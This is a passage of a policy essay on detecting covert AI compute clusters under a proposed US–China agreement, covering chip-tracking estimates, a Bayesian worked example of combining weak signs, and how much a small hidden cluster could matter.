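A hidden cluster can't be larger than the supply of untracked chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to set a rough upper limit. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents worldwide to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of that remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

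That limit isn't firm. Investigators may know which company owns a chip without knowing where it is, and a government could take over chips from a company whose purchases were fully documented. The number of chips made in China is also uncertain.

The AI Futures Project made a more detailed estimate in July 2026 for *Plan A*, its scenario of an agreement between the United States and China. According to a reader who quotes the plan's supplement on covert projects, the estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that a competent Chinese diversion effort starts a year before the deal. Under those conditions, the effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with 80 percent confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

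The same reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100e. Someone on the team's side replied that this figure is "before accounting for detection". In the scenario branch that follows a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million.

| Quantity | Share of 200 million H100e | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80 percent interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
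| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80 percent interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |

The interval and the median may describe different quantities, because the interval covers only what China could divert without being detected, while the median apparently ignores detection. The median is also slightly more than the present capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known site in the world, although chips as efficient as those projected for Omaha could provide that much computing capacity using about 300 megawatts.

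The estimate assumes, among other things, that the state prepares for one year. That is long enough to matter because the stock of chips grows so fast. More than half of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was sold that year, so a state that began diverting chips at the start of 2025 could have drawn on most of the world's stock. A state that began earlier would have more time to set up front companies, but the chips it diverted first would soon be a small part of the total.

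The requirement of "unambiguous evidence" is also hard to meet. The estimate counts a hidden project as a success for China even if the United States strongly suspects it exists but cannot prove it.

The hardest assumption to accept is that American enforcement would be competent. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is about 3 percent of all the capacity sold worldwide, more than twice the 1.4 percent at the top of the AI Futures Project's interval. The comparison is imperfect, because those chips went to many buyers and investigators have documented a good part of the trade. Plan A would also track chips much more strictly than the United States did in those years. Still, a government relying on the controls of 2025 should expect the hidden share to be larger than 1.4 percent.

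Other statements about Plan A agree, but they come from the same team. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most of these are in enormous data centers and the rest appear in the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that states could declare.

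The AI Futures Project calls its covert-project model a best guess. It says that team members had different intuitions while writing and that it still has "substantial uncertainty". The open questions it lists include whether governments could act now to make covert projects much harder, and how much a hidden project could learn by training on the answers of stronger models.

### Putting weak signs together

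A hidden site might show several weak signs, none of which is proof on its own. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them. For each sign, it multiplies the odds that a building hides a cluster by how often hidden clusters show the sign, divided by how often buildings without one do.

Suppose analysts are studying large industrial buildings, and 1 in 200 contains a hidden cluster. The percentages in the next table are hypothetical.

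| Sign | Hidden clusters that show it | Innocent buildings that show it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady power demand day and night | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Cooling plant too big for the building | 60% | 12% | 5 |
| Newly hired staff with data center skills | 30% | 5% | 6 |

A building that shows only the third sign has about a 3 percent chance of hiding a cluster. If it shows all three, and the signs are independent, the odds are:

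(1 ÷ 199) × 4 × 5 × 6 ≈ 0.60, or a probability of about 38 percent

That would easily justify an inspection, though not an accusation.

The signs probably aren't independent. A cold-storage warehouse or chemical plant that runs around the clock is also likely to have heavy cooling. Suppose that 48 percent of the innocent buildings with steady power demand also have oversized cooling plant, instead of 12 percent. The cooling then adds little once analysts know about the power, and its ratio falls to 60 ÷ 48, or 1.25:

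(1 ÷ 199) × 4 × 1.25 × 6 ≈ 0.15, or a probability of about 13 percent

An analyst who ignored the connection would overestimate the probability nearly threefold. Looking for signs with different causes avoids this error. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise say that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. A customs record or a whistleblower's account adds more to a picture of cooling towers than a power bill does, because a cold store wouldn't usually produce such a record or account.

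A state that disguises a site well may suppress several physical signs at once, so finding nothing in the images or the power records is less reassuring than two independent clean results would be. But concealment can also create evidence. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state would attract suspicion by closing off a stretch of coast, or by refusing treaty terms that allowed underwater sensors there.

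### Does a small hidden cluster matter?

Some critics think the size of the hidden share is the wrong thing to worry about. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that researchers might discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centers would then only delay the danger. Another reader, commenting on *Plan A*, objects that if a human brain performs the equivalent of about one quadrillion operations a second, a hidden project with 1.5 million H100e would have the raw computing power of millions of brains.

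If ordinary progress in algorithms keeps cutting the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a hidden cluster of 500,000 H100e could after three years do what would take 13.5 million H100e with today's methods. This assumes that every improvement reaches the hidden project.

Plan A would let declared projects keep growing while the two governments held back algorithmic progress. This would favor the declared projects, because a covert project can copy published algorithms but has to build its own data centers. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100 equivalents goes to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the covert project has.

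The AI Futures Project estimates that an *intelligence explosion*, a period when AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement, would take a covert project about six times as long with a tenth of the computing capacity, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same factor applied to each further tenfold cut, a project with 1/200 of the capacity would take about 62 times as long. Progress that took the declared projects four months would take the hidden one about 20 years, or between 6 and 40 years across the interval. The extrapolation is crude, but it is consistent with the figure in Astral Codex Ten of more than a decade for a hidden project to gain a decisive advantage.

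None of this rules out a sudden breakthrough. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the response that new designs have rarely leapt ahead using far less computing than the leaders. A commenter on AI 2040 says that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but gives no source. University researchers have had little computing capacity for years and strong reasons to look for such a design, so their failure to find one is some evidence that it is hard to find. That evidence is weaker for a future in which AI systems do much of the searching.

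The importance of a small hidden cluster depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. If declared projects continue under supervision, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips falls further behind every year. If the agreement halts frontier development, the same cluster might host the most advanced project in the world, and its owner could use the halt to catch up or pull ahead. A complete halt therefore requires much better detection than a joint slowdown.

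Letting declared capacity grow also carries a risk. The AI policy researcher Tom Davidson compares the extra chips to "dry tinder" because states could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo responds that the parties should destroy the data centers they built after the deal if it breaks down, but they would have to do this just as they stopped trusting each other.
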